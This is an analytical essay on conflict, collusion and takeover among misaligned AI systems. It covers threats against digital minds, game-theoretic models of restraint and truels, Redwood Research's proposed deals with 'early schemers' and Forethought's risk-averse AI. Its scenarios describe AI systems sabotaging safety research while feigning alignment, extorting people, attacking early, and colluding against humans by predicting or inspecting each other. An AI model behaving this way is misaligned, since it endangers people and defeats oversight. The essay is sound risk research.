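Threats can lead to outcomes worse than death. Baumann counts them as an important source of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. A threatener may want to raise the stakes until the target gives in. If it has already threatened to kill everyone the target cares about, it can raise the stakes further only by threatening something the target considers worse, such as keeping those people alive and in pain.

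The victims might be what researchers call *digital minds*, meaning software that has experiences. These might include detailed simulations of people, or AI systems themselves. Nobody knows whether software can suffer. If it can, a threatener could create victims instead of capturing them, and only its computing power would limit their number. It would still need a target that cared about them. C might, and so might many people. Even if A had no interest in human welfare, it might care about copies of itself, which B could then threaten.

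Punishment can go on after it has stopped being useful. If B refuses A's demand, A may hurt B to show other systems that its threats are serious, but a vengeful A would want to hurt B even if no other system found out. Macé and colleagues cite a review of research on human revenge, which found that people do not seem to think about deterrence when they decide how to retaliate. Some of their retaliation makes no sense as deterrence. Many belief systems have also included extreme punishments, such as eternal torment for sinners. These human examples are weak evidence about AI, but they are relevant to systems that learn by imitating people.

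A spiteful system might hurt people even if no other system cares about them, because it does not need their suffering to influence anybody. If system A only wanted to frustrate system B, people would be safe from A's spite unless B cared about them. But if A wanted to frustrate anyone who had preferences, people would be among its targets. Training against many different opponents might produce this broader kind of spite, because "find out what the other side wants and prevent it" is a simpler rule than a separate grudge against each opponent. The broader kind is rare in humans. According to Macé and colleagues, a wish to harm members of other groups is more widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

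Redwood Research considers it unlikely that AI systems would want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. It estimates that, if a takeover happened, such motives would add about an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. Training involves humans constantly, so a system could end up with odd preferences about them, but Redwood Research expects that a system that thought carefully about its goals would probably settle on something less specific. These figures are guesses about deaths, so they are a poor guide to how much suffering spite might cause.

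### Is avoiding conflict good whatever the systems want?

Some people reply that they don't care whether misaligned AI systems fight each other. Suppose A wants to fill the universe with lists of prime numbers and B wants to fill it with steel spheres. If B deletes A's lists and A melts B's spheres, both lose something, but nothing that people valued. People would be no worse off if A got the opposite of what it wants than if it got its way. Extortion between the two would be equally harmless, since B would threaten A's lists rather than people.

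People who make this objection add that wars end, because two systems that expected to fight forever would have little reason to start. They think anyone worried about extreme suffering should worry more about partial success at alignment, which might produce a system that wants humans to exist but doesn't care whether they are happy. That system could keep people alive in misery for a very long time without fighting anyone.

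The objection is correct about the lists and the spheres, and also that partial alignment can be dangerous, since C's concern for human life made people worth threatening. But it covers only what A and B are fighting over, and people could also be hurt by how they fight. B may destroy a power grid to get at the prime numbers, and the people who depend on the grid will die even though they have no stake in the dispute. The argument that wars end is weaker still, because a short war can kill everyone.

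Macé and colleagues accept much of the objection. In their 2023 post, they say that conflict between AIs can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of the AIs is sufficiently aligned with human intentions. If none is, the AIs may ignore what people want whether or not they fight each other.

The earlier example of a disputed 100-unit prize shows why alignment matters. If C uses everything it gets for people's benefit, they benefit from 50 units under an even split with A, and from 40 on average under a war. If the dispute is between A and B, people get nothing from the prize either way. Leaving collateral harm aside, preventing the war is worth 10 units to people in the first case and nothing in the second.

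This is a problem for Macé and colleagues, who also expect their work to matter most if alignment fails. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if some developers succeed at alignment and others fail. In that case, making A less spiteful could prevent a war between A and C, and people would benefit through C. Macé and colleagues add that spite could make it harder for aligned systems to form alliances that deter misaligned ones.

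Their concession is also limited to wars that waste resources. They treat a desire to harm others as a separate danger, which exists whether or not either side is aligned. A system that doesn't share people's goals may still take account of what they want because it needs them. As long as A and B depend on human power plants and repair crews, a settlement between them might leave people with something that a war would destroy.

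Finnveden gives other reasons to care how misaligned systems treat each other. Some might have values that partly overlap with ours, so a war between them would destroy things we would have liked. Some might care about people a little, as A and B do in the race to claim resources. Even slight concern could help us, because a system that gained most of the universe could give humans a good life in the solar system while giving up very little.

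Finnveden's remaining reason is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may be large enough to contain many civilizations that reason as we do. If so, and we decide to help agents with other goals, our decision is evidence that distant agents will decide similarly and help us. We might therefore have a reason to care about what A and B want even if we would gain nothing from them directly. Some researchers find this reasoning confused, and it would be risky to base a decision about A and B on it alone.

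### If neither system cares about people at all

Now suppose that A and B don't care at all whether humans survive, and that there is no C. Collateral harm is still possible, because it doesn't depend on either system caring about people. Either system could also still extort people who control something it needs. Threatening people to influence the other AI system no longer works, unless that system needs those people, who might be the engineers who keep it running. Spite can still lead to suffering, and so can threats against digital minds if one of the systems cares about its copies.

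Despite these possible harms, people wouldn't necessarily be better off if A and B made peace. Avoiding war can save a great many lives while humans hold enough leverage to be included in a settlement, or while the two systems remain rivals without fighting. But if A and B agree to divide everything between them and no longer need people, their industrial growth will probably kill everyone anyway. Preventing the war would then give people some more time, but by letting the two systems join forces against them.

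The argument that peace could prevent suffering is stronger. A spiteful system at war might create or keep alive large numbers of minds to hurt them, whereas two indifferent systems at peace would have no reason to do so. If an exclusive settlement is the only alternative to war, this is the main way peace could still be better for anyone besides A and B. The argument depends on whether the systems are spiteful or willing to use suffering as a threat, and, for digital minds, on whether software can suffer.

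## Competition for human output as a limit on what an AI takes

As long as A and B still want things that people produce, a system that treats people badly could lose their output to its rival. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Henry Thompson, revised June 2026) models this argument for rivalry.

### Stealing everything or taking part

In Thompson's example, A wants zinc for its own projects, and humans own the mines. If a government could credibly punish theft, A would buy the zinc, but Thompson assumes that A can escape or undo any punishment. A can still trade, but it does better by *stealing* all the zinc at once or by *skimming*, which means taking some and leaving people enough that they prefer to stay. B controls a neighboring area, where A cannot take anything. If A steals, people can move some of their production to B's area.

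A faces this choice every year. People stay as long as A skims, but if it steals everything even once, they leave for good. Let $S$ be what A gets in a year when it steals everything, $T$ in a year of skimming, and $s$ in each year after people have left, with $S > T > s$. Trade would bring A less than $s$, so it never trades. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures A's patience. If $\delta$ is 0.9, A values 100 units next year as much as 90 units now.

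Skimming forever is worth $T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots$, which adds up to $T/(1-\delta)$. Stealing is worth $S$ this year and $s$ in every later year. A therefore prefers to skim, or is at least indifferent, when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T.$$

The right side is what A gains this year by stealing instead of skimming. The left side is the drop in A's income after the year of the theft, discounted because it comes a year later.

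Suppose $S$ is 100, $T$ is 60 and $s$ is 20. If A steals, it gains 40 units this year and loses 40 in every later year. The condition becomes $80\delta \geq 40$, so A holds back if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. If fewer people can leave, so that A still gets 50 units a year after a theft, it loses only 10 units in each later year and holds back only if $\delta$ is at least 0.8.

People do not do well even if A holds back, because A still takes 60 units from them every year and gives them nothing in return. The model explains only why A might not take everything.

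### What a rival adds

Thompson next considers a single system that people cannot escape, and arrives at the same inequality. This time $s$ is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. The idea comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wondered why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who defeated bandits but taxed heavily, to the bandits. His answer was that a thief who settles down and keeps other thieves out benefits from what his victims produce later, so he takes only part of it to give them a reason to keep working.

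Restraint therefore doesn't require a rival if the ruler is patient enough. Thompson expects an AI system to be very patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, hoping they would be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful system with a low $\delta$ would steal.

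But Thompson accepts that the single system, though patient, might still enslave people, and argues that it would then feed, educate and treat them as far as this increased what it could extract from them. That may be better than extinction, but people would be far worse off than in the first example of A and B, where humans kept 50 or 60 units.

A rival makes stealing from people less attractive to an AI. Suppose that after AI A steals from them, people with nowhere else to go would still produce 50 units a year for it. If A's rival, B, is nearby, many of them leave, and A gets only 20 units a year. The minimum patience A needs to hold back from stealing then falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

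A rival can also reduce how much A takes. According to Olson, a secure ruler raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce what he collects. Suppose people would produce 200 units if A took nothing, and 2 units less for each percentage point that A takes. With no rival, A takes 50%, so people produce 100 units and keep 50. If they would leave for B's area whenever A took more than 40%, A takes 40%. People then produce 120 units and keep 72, which is 22 more than before, while A gets 48, only 2 fewer.

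Thompson's model, however, treats $T$ as fixed. If competition forces A to skim less, stealing everything becomes more tempting by comparison. In the zinc example, lowering $T$ from 60 to 40 while $s$ stays at 20 raises the patience A needs to keep skimming from 0.5 to 0.75. Fierce competition for people could therefore lead an impatient system to stop skimming and steal everything. A rival makes theft less likely only if it lowers $s$ enough to make up for the lower $T$.

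### Whether people could leave

For most of history, rulers had rivals but their subjects could not easily move. Serfs could not leave the land, and free peasants had few other places to go, so a ruler gained little by treating them better. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, argue that rulers in this position compete by fighting over territory, not by lowering taxes. In their model, competing lords spend so much on warriors that total output can be lower than with no state at all, and more competition makes things worse.

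The comparison between a market for people and a single ruler omits the case where people can't leave. In that case, two rulers may be worse for them than one, because the two may fight over them. So the argument for rivalry depends heavily on how much human output can move.

Some human output can move quickly from A to B. If their data centers are on the same grid, the operators of a power plant could redirect electricity from A to B. Engineers could send software or designs to B in seconds. But nobody can move a zinc mine, and a chip factory takes years to build. The people who run mines and factories could leave only if A did not stop them, and a system that no government can punish might well be able to close the roads.

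B must also offer something better. Thompson suggests that B might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If B is as impatient as A and would also steal everything, people gain nothing by moving. Even a patient B might raise its take after people arrived. If A and B are the only systems and people have sworn never to return to A, B has no competition for them. People would still be right to leave as long as B took less than a thieving A would, but to keep B's take low they would need a third system or a willingness to go back.

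For this limit to hold, the systems must also not collude. If A and B agreed to take the same share, people would have no reason to move between them, and Thompson treats this as one way of entirely losing the option to leave.

Competition among people can also undo the benefits of competition between AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Suppose A needs zinc from only one mining region, and ten regions could supply it. The regions will undercut one another until none of them gains anything by selling, however much A needs the zinc.

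The regions could avoid this by bargaining together, but the benefits would then go to whoever controlled the zinc, and not necessarily to anyone else. In a computed example, Mohseni finds that a small group that controls what the AI depends on can stay better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent of humans. The rest of the population becomes worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI cares about them or the small group shares its gains.

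### How much human output is worth

A and B will compete for human output only while it is useful to them. Mohseni measures an AI's independence from humans by the fraction $\theta$ of its full output that it could produce without them. Suppose two or more AIs bid to partner with humans, who can work with only one of them. If full output is 100 units and the winner gives humans a share $x$ of the resources, the winner produces $100(1-x)$ and each loser produces $100\theta$. The AIs raise their bids until winning is no better than losing, which happens when $x = 1 - \theta$.

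Competition among AIs could raise the human share of output to at most the fraction that the AIs cannot produce without human help. That limit is 80% if they could produce only 20% of their full output without humans, and 5% if they could produce 95%. Adding more AIs does not change the limit, because none will pay more for human help than it is worth.

The same thing happens in the zinc model. If A's robots can run the mines, A still gets zinc after people leave, so $s$ rises. With $S$ at 100 and $T$ at 60, A needs more patience as $s$ rises.

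| What A gets each year after stealing ($s$) | Patience needed for restraint ($\delta$) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 55 | 0.89 |
| 60 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

Once the robots can produce 60 units a year, A gives up nothing by driving people out. At that point even an extremely patient system would steal, whether or not B were present.

Thompson replies that human output could stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A might be better than people at mining zinc but still benefit from leaving the mining to them if it had more important uses for its computing power, such as designing tiny machines.

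Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the principle of comparative advantage assumes both parties continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Suppose the people of a farming region produce goods worth 10 units a year to an AI, which could get 30 units a year by covering their fields with solar panels. The AI gains more by trading with them than by leaving them idle, but it gains the most by taking their land.

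Human work could lose much of its market value well before this point. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI reaches the average person's competence and ability to coordinate. Specialists' wages fall by 30% and those of the people who coordinate them by 46%, although everyone keeps working. If AI then gets better at coordination, some of the human coordinators lose their jobs. In this model, people can stay worth employing alongside more capable AI only by accepting lower pay. Mohseni points out that what people add must be worth at least as much as the resources they need to live as well as they did before AI, so having a job that adds something is not enough.

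Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the end of this process. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, which could maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. Thompson argues that a self-sufficient system would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit any harm it did by accident. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, since such a system could take any land or energy it wanted.

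### Rivalry without war

In Thompson's model of competition, A and B never fight, and neither can take anything from the other's area. A loses income after a theft because people move their production. A treaty in which A and B promised not to attack each other, but left people free to move between them, would not change the inequality. A treaty that required each to turn away people fleeing from the other would stop people from leaving. The model is therefore an argument against the second treaty, but not against preventing destructive conflict.

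War could make theft more likely. Olson observed that a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year will seize anything worth more than a year's taxes on it. Backups would not make A patient, since a copy of A can't collect zinc from a mine that B has captured. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.9 in peacetime, high enough that it doesn't steal even when $s$ is 50. If war leaves A with only a 50% chance of still holding the area each year, its effective discount factor falls to 0.45, and it steals even when $s$ is 20. A front line between the two areas could also stop people from leaving.

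Something similar happened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after a 2009 military operation drove a rebel group out of villages it had been taxing. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) found that the rebels withdrew to the surrounding forest and robbed the same villages for the next four to five years. In the targeted villages, kidnappings rose by 24 percentage points a year and rapes by 18. The rebels were not taking revenge or trying to win the villages back, and they avoided places where soldiers were stationed. One villager explained that armed groups without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

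An earlier peace treaty with other rebel groups, in 2004, did not lead to a similar rise in violence in the villages it affected, although it encouraged new armed groups to form. These were human rebels facing a weak state, so the comparison with AI systems is loose. But the findings support the model's most relevant claim, that a thief who loses secure control has less reason to hold back.

Thompson considers a case in which many AI systems have weak claims to the same zinc and each expects only one chance to take it. People could respond by producing just enough for themselves, leaving almost nothing to steal. A system that wanted more would have to pay in advance. If the zinc were worth 50 units on delivery to system A, and A could earn 30 units by ignoring people and doing something else, A would pay as long as it valued later delivery at 60% or more of immediate delivery. Thompson takes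 the idea from research on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

This protection is weaker than it seems, because in the model A can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. A could also threaten to hurt them unless they produced more. It might be especially likely to do this during a war with B, when it needed zinc quickly and could not count on controlling the mines for long.

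## Gaining allies, informants and time from AI rivalry

Once A's robots can run the zinc mines, people can no longer protect themselves by moving their output to B's area. But they might still benefit from the rivalry between A and B. The two systems might weaken each other, or one might help people against the other. Each might also delay attacking people because of what its rival would do next.

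### A three-way duel

Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied a simple version of the first case, which they call a *truel*, a duel with three players. Suppose A, B and humans all fire at the same moment, and any survivors fire again until at most one is left. A always hits its target, B hits 80% of the time and humans hit 50% of the time. Each fires at its strongest opponent, so A aims at B, while B and humans both aim at A.

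B dies in the first round. A survives that round only if both B and humans miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody fires at humans in the first round, so 90% of the time they are the only survivors. In the other 10%, A kills them in the second round, and they have a 50% chance of killing A at the same time. Humans, the weakest player, therefore survive with probability 0.9, and A, the strongest, survives with probability 0.05.

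Nearly all of the humans' safety comes from A and B shooting at each other, rather than from how well humans shoot. If humans had no weapons, B would still kill A 80% of the time, and humans would survive with probability 0.8.

Suppose instead that A and B agree to shoot humans first. A never misses, so humans have no chance. Or suppose that A and B fire at each other as before, but each of those shots also has a 30% chance of killing humans. Humans then survive only if neither shot kills them and A dies, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.44. If all three agree not to shoot, humans are certain to survive.

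The value of peace to humans thus depends on who is party to it. Compared with the war with stray shots, a truce among A, B and humans raises humans' chance of survival by 56 percentage points, while an agreement between A and B to deal with humans first lowers it by 44 points.

The 90% figure depends heavily on everyone firing at once. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral used the same three accuracies but had one randomly chosen player fire at a time. The weakest player still survives most often, but only 36% of the time, against 35% for the middle player and 29% for the strongest. Simultaneous fire usually kills both stronger players, but when players fire one at a time, the weakest must still fight the second after the first dies. The table applies the two firing rules to the same four cases.

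| What the players do | Humans survive if all fire at once | Humans survive if one fires at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Each aims at its strongest opponent | 90% | 36% |
| The same, but shots between A and B may also kill humans | 44% | 27% |
| A and B both aim at humans first | 0% | 9% |
| All three hold their fire | 100% | 100% |

The 90% also depends on B firing at A. Since A never misses, B will die in the first round whatever it does, so it loses nothing by firing at humans instead, which would cut their chance of survival to 10%. Taking turns protects humans less, but it gives B a reason to fire at A. By Amengual and Toral's figures, aiming at humans would cut B's chance of survival from 35% to 29%.

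Weakness is an advantage only if the gap in strength is moderate. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, gives a formula for the version in which players take turns at random. If A, B and humans have accuracies $a$, $b$ and $h$, humans win with probability

$$\frac{h(2a+h)}{(a+b+h)(a+h)}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, this is 36% when $h$ is 0.5, but only 10% when $h$ is 0.1. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) gives an example with one player who hits 70% of the time and three who hit 5%, 10% and 15%. All three weak players aim at the strong one, but its expected payoff is still between 0.49 and 0.67, depending on who shoots first, and none of the others gets more than 0.20.

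Adding more AI systems could also lead one of them to target humans first. Archetti found that in a duel among four players of similar skill, the second-weakest does best by shooting the weakest, although the weakest still wins most often.

A truce among all three would be hard to keep. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies truels, or three-way duels, in which nobody ever misses. It finds that holding fire is never an equilibrium, because somebody always does better by shooting. But if all the players fire at once, an enforceable agreement to hold fire is stable. Even without enforcement, a player who breaks the agreement may gain little in a truel that lasts several rounds, because they must then fight whoever is left.

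In the example, if A broke the truce by shooting B, it would have an even chance of dying in its next exchange with humans. That risk might deter A, but humans would die in the same exchange whether or not they hit A.

### Paying one system to help against another

People can recruit one misaligned AI system against another instead of waiting for them to fight. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying a weak misaligned system to help prevent a stronger one from taking over. A *schemer* is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals while working toward its own.

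The proposal starts with a story set in 2028, in which a system called CoCo-Q does all of an AI company's software engineering. It would seize power if it could, but it is too weak to overpower the company, let alone humanity. So it mostly does its job, and sabotages safety research when the risk is low. Nobody discovers that CoCo-Q is misaligned, and nine months later the company deploys its successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and is strong enough to take over.

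Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this. The company would donate money to a foundation that promotes CoCo-Q's goals, as long as those goals are harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether CoCo-Q had kept its word. In return, CoCo-Q would show people how it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and tell them about security weaknesses it had found.

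CoCo-Q might accept because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research defines an early system as one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Its developers will soon replace it, so it can get much of what it wants only if a successor takes over and serves its predecessor's goals. The successor might happen to have the same goals, but if training produces goals more or less at random, it probably won't. The successor might reward its predecessor for helping, but the two cannot agree on terms before the successor exists. The early system could also try to shape the successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers had failed at the same task without that constraint.

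The early system therefore has reason to see its successor as a rival, and humans have an advantage over that successor because they already exist and can negotiate. Redwood Research compares the early system to a resident of a besieged city who considers betraying the city in hope of a reward from the conquerors. Such traitors have had mixed success. A city could not afford to pay every resident to stay loyal, but humans might need to pay only one or a few AI systems.

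Suppose A exists now, and B is a stronger system that its developers plan to train next. B has a 40% chance of taking over and A has a 1% chance, so humans have a 59% chance of staying in control. With A's help, humans could eliminate A's chance and cut B's to 20%, which would raise their own to 80%. They promise A 5% of the world's resources if they stay in control. If they keep their promise, humans get 76% of the resources on average (80% of 95%), and A gets 4% instead of 1%. A expects to gain from the deal if it thinks humans are more than 25% likely to keep their promise.

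If A and B already exist and are equally strong, people could offer a reward to whichever informs on the other first. A might then inform because it expects B to. Neither could safely plan a joint takeover unless it was confident that the other would turn down the reward.

But a system rewarded for accusing its rival has a reason to invent accusations. In Clymer's story, officials ignored true warnings about U3 because they came from its competitors. So people should reward AIs mainly for things people can check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is most optimistic about buying evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately. Some useful work, such as safety research, may take much longer to assess. A promise not to attempt a takeover is even harder to verify, because a system waiting for a better opportunity behaves like one that has given up.

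The same analysis notes that there may be little time for such deals. If AI improves very quickly, a system might go from being too weak for people to need a deal with it to being too strong to accept anything they could offer. People might also refuse to help a system whose goals they found abhorrent, such as one that wanted to torture digital minds, even if refusing meant some risk from a later system.

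### Why a system might not believe the offer

Once A has admitted that it is misaligned and told people what it knows, they have most of what they wanted and could delete A and keep the money. As in the earlier example of preventive war, nothing would force the stronger side to keep its promise. A could not sue, because AI systems are not legal persons.

A also has reason to doubt that the offer is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that people routinely lie to AI systems during tests and that developers control much of what a system sees. An offer of money for a confession looks very much like a test. If it is one, a system that accepts reveals its misalignment and gets nothing. Even discussing terms is risky for A, because by default people remember what it said and A does not.

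People can offer more to make up for A's doubts. If A thought there was only a 10% chance of payment in the example above, it would want more than 12.5% of the world's resources instead of 5%. However, Redwood Research notes that an extremely generous offer may be less believable. Competition between AI companies could also make promises less credible, because a company struggling to keep up has more reason to break them.

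Redwood Research suggests paying AI systems through a foundation whose trustees have a legal duty to represent the systems' interests, so that a system would not have to trust the company that built it. Companies could also build a record of keeping promises by making small payments right away for improvements they can see. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies publicly promise never to lie to an AI system when a special phrase is present. This would help only if the system believed that the company had this policy and was following it.

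*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers the credibility problem easier to solve than earlier work suggested, partly because people could focus on deals they can complete soon. Such deals do not require a company to promise resources it may never control. A company has no authority to give away 5% of the world, for example, and even a government could not easily bind its successors to do so.

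A's promises are also hard to believe, since it could accept the deal and continue its sabotage. Paying later helps, because A has a reason to want humans to stay in control if it gets its money only when they are still in control in ten years.

### Systems that would settle for little

An AI system can fully believe a promise and still value it less than its chance of taking over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AI systems so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. They would then prefer a small, fairly safe payment to a gamble on taking over.

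In its main example, a system values having $w$ dollars at

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

This value starts at 0 and never rises above 1. It is already 0.99 at \$500, so the whole universe is worth barely more to the system than \$500. Suppose a takeover attempt would succeed with probability $p$ and leave the system with nothing if it failed. The attempt is then worth about $p$. If the system thinks people will pay it $x$ dollars with probability $q$, accepting is worth $q(1 - e^{-0.01x})$. The system prefers to be paid when

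$$x > 100 \ln\left(\frac{q}{q-p}\right).$$

This has a solution only if $q$ is greater than $p$, that is, only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. The table compares the smallest sufficient offer, in whole dollars, with the offer needed for a *risk-neutral* system, which values every additional unit of resources equally.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Price of the risk-averse system | Price of a risk-neutral system |
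|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | \$22 | 20% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | \$82 | 56% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | \$394 | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | 51% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Training might not produce exactly this attitude to risk, but there is a lot of room for error. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would want \$3.94 million in the third case, which is still far less than most of the universe. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because a system that cared about almost nothing beyond its first few dollars would rather steal a near-certain \$10 than work for a larger payment that might never come.

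Rivalry can decide whether such a deal is possible. Suppose A would have a 60% chance of taking over if B stood aside, but only a 50% chance if B opposed it. If A thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay, B's opposition moves A from the last row of the table, where no payment would satisfy it, to the row above, where \$394 would. If A and B agreed to attack together, they could raise A's chance of taking over again, to a level where no payment would be enough.

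The same trait would let B buy A's silence for little money. A would take whichever offer it considered more reliable, B's or the humans'. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that people may be outbid for the help of easily satisfied systems. Redwood Research hopes that human promises will be more convincing than those of a system that does not exist yet, but B may already exist and be able to show A its own code.

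It is also uncertain whether risk aversion would lead a system to inform on other AIs. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* worried that training might produce schemers too cautious to do anything risky, including accepting deals. The commenter also doubted that a badly misaligned system would remain risk-averse in situations very unlike those in training. This is a serious problem because a real opportunity to take over would be unlike anything developers could safely include in training.

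### Holding back

A may also delay an attack because fighting humans would leave it exposed to B. Suppose A controls 20 of the world's 100 units, B controls 20 and humans control 60, as in the first example of rivalry without war. If A attacks the humans, it has an even chance of seizing their 60 units and otherwise loses everything. Attacking gives A an expected 40 units (half of 80), more than the 20 it has now, so it attacks.

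Suppose that winning would weaken A so much that B would then have a 60% chance of destroying it. The attack is worth only 16 units to A (40% of 40), so A holds back. This works even if B does not care about humans, as long as B is ready to take advantage of A's weakness.

A promise by A and B never to attack each other would remove this protection. A would again expect 40 units from attacking humans, even if the promise did not mention humans and both systems meant it purely as a defense. Training that made A and B more likely to keep such a promise could therefore prevent a war between them but start one against humans. The promise would be safer if it lapsed whenever one of them attacked humans, because A would still risk an attack by B.

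A delay helps people only if they use it, for example to improve their defenses or find out which systems are misaligned. But A would be growing stronger too, and waiting would favor A if its chance of winning rose faster than people's ability to stop it.

### Striking too early

Fear of rivals can also make a system attack sooner. Suppose A's goal leaves no room for sharing. To achieve it, A must defeat humans and then win a contest against every other AI system, in which each system, including A, has an equal chance. A has a 10% chance of defeating humans this year, 20% next year and 40% the year after.

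If the number of AI systems, including A, grows from two to three to four, A's overall chance of success rises from 5% to about 7% and then 10%, so it waits. If the number grows from two to five to twelve, A's chance falls from 5% to 4% and then about 3%, so it does best to attack this year, even though the attack will fail nine times out of ten. A system whose developers are about to replace it has even less reason to wait.

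A failed attack would reveal the danger while people could still respond. An early attack might also kill fewer people than a later one. Suppose a successful attack kills all 8 billion people and a failed attack kills 50 million. An attack this year, with a 10% chance of success, would kill 845 million people on average. An attack in two years, with a 40% chance of success, would kill about 3.2 billion on average. If an AI was going to attack anyway, people are better off when its rivals make it attack early.

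However, if A would not have used violence without rivals, their presence accounts for all 845 million of those expected deaths. This is partly true of Clymer's U3, which became more violent because it was racing other systems.

A warning also helps only if people act on it. If five systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. To lower that risk, people would have to respond to the first failed attempt by stopping the other systems as well as the one that attacked. That would be difficult if they depended on those systems for their economy or defense.

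Paying weak systems to cooperate could mean fewer failed attacks, and so fewer warnings. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this objection to risk-averse AI, asking whether the first system to rebel would then be one that nobody could stop. The reply was that if an AI system showed people compelling evidence of misalignment in return for payment, this would warn them much as a failed attack would, but without the damage. However, a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that a system might be unable to prove its misalignment to skeptics, who could say that it confessed only because it was paid to.

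## Whether rival AI systems would settle with each other and leave humans out

People can no longer use the rivalry between AI systems A and B if the two settle with each other. Once A and B have agreed to divide the world, people gain nothing by rewarding A for watching B, and a warning from A about B may be part of their plan.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems much smarter than people to settle with each other and leave humans out. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagined humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different goals, and thought the natural outcome was that the 20 would cooperate with each other but not with humans. They would only need to see that they could all do better together and be clever enough to find a way. Using incentives to keep them from cooperating would work only if none of the 20 found a way around those incentives.

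### Why different goals might not keep them apart

In the first example, A and B each controlled 20 of the world's 100 units while they remained rivals, and humans controlled 60. Suppose A and B could attempt a joint takeover that would leave them with nothing if it failed. If they can hold each other to an even split afterwards, success is worth 50 units to each, so they will try if their chance of success is above 40%.

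If two rival AI systems can't settle with each other, they will fight over what they have taken. Suppose the war destroys 40 units and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. A successful takeover is then worth 30 units to each on average, and they will still attempt it if its chance of success is above 67%. So the two could act together against humans even if each expected the other to turn on it later, though they would be more willing to try if they could settle.

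Two AI systems with far-reaching goals could work together against humans and postpone their own conflict until humans have lost. Some people object that such systems can't really be allies, because each wants the whole universe. But they would have no reason to work together only if their goals were exact opposites, for example if one wanted as many staples as possible and the other wanted as few as possible.

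Unequal strength is a bigger obstacle. If B would win the later war nine times out of ten, even a successful takeover is worth only 6 units to A, so A would do better to remain a rival and keep its 20. A would join only if it could rely on B to share. Yudkowsky and others have proposed several ways for AI systems to get this assurance.

### Predicting each other

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that rival AI systems could settle with each other without communicating. There are many ways to reason badly, but good reasoners should become more alike as they improve. One superintelligent system could therefore predict what another would do by examining its own reasoning. Ruthenis compares the two systems to criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms. A third criminal,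 whom they barely know, tells a different story and looks like the liar, though nobody meant to harm him. Humans would be in the third criminal's position.

Suppose people question two AI systems, A and B, separately about whether they are plotting together. If both stay silent, each can expect 30 units from the plot. If both confess, each gets a reward of 10. If only one confesses, it gets 40 and the other gets nothing. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more units by confessing.

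But suppose A thinks B will make the same choice with probability $r$. Silence is then worth $30r$ to A, and confessing is worth $10r + 40(1-r)$, or $40 - 30r$. Silence is better when $r$ is above two thirds.

Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. A's silence does not cause B's, so on one standard view A should confess however similar they are. It is also unclear that $r$ would be high, since two excellent reasoners with different goals and information may choose differently. Ruthenis considers whether A could pretend to cooperate and then betray B, and replies that B would have thought of the same trick, so both would see that it leaves them worse off. That reply also assumes that they think very alike.

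### Reading each other's code

One AI could rely on another with less guesswork if it could inspect the other's code. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs made by another that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design.

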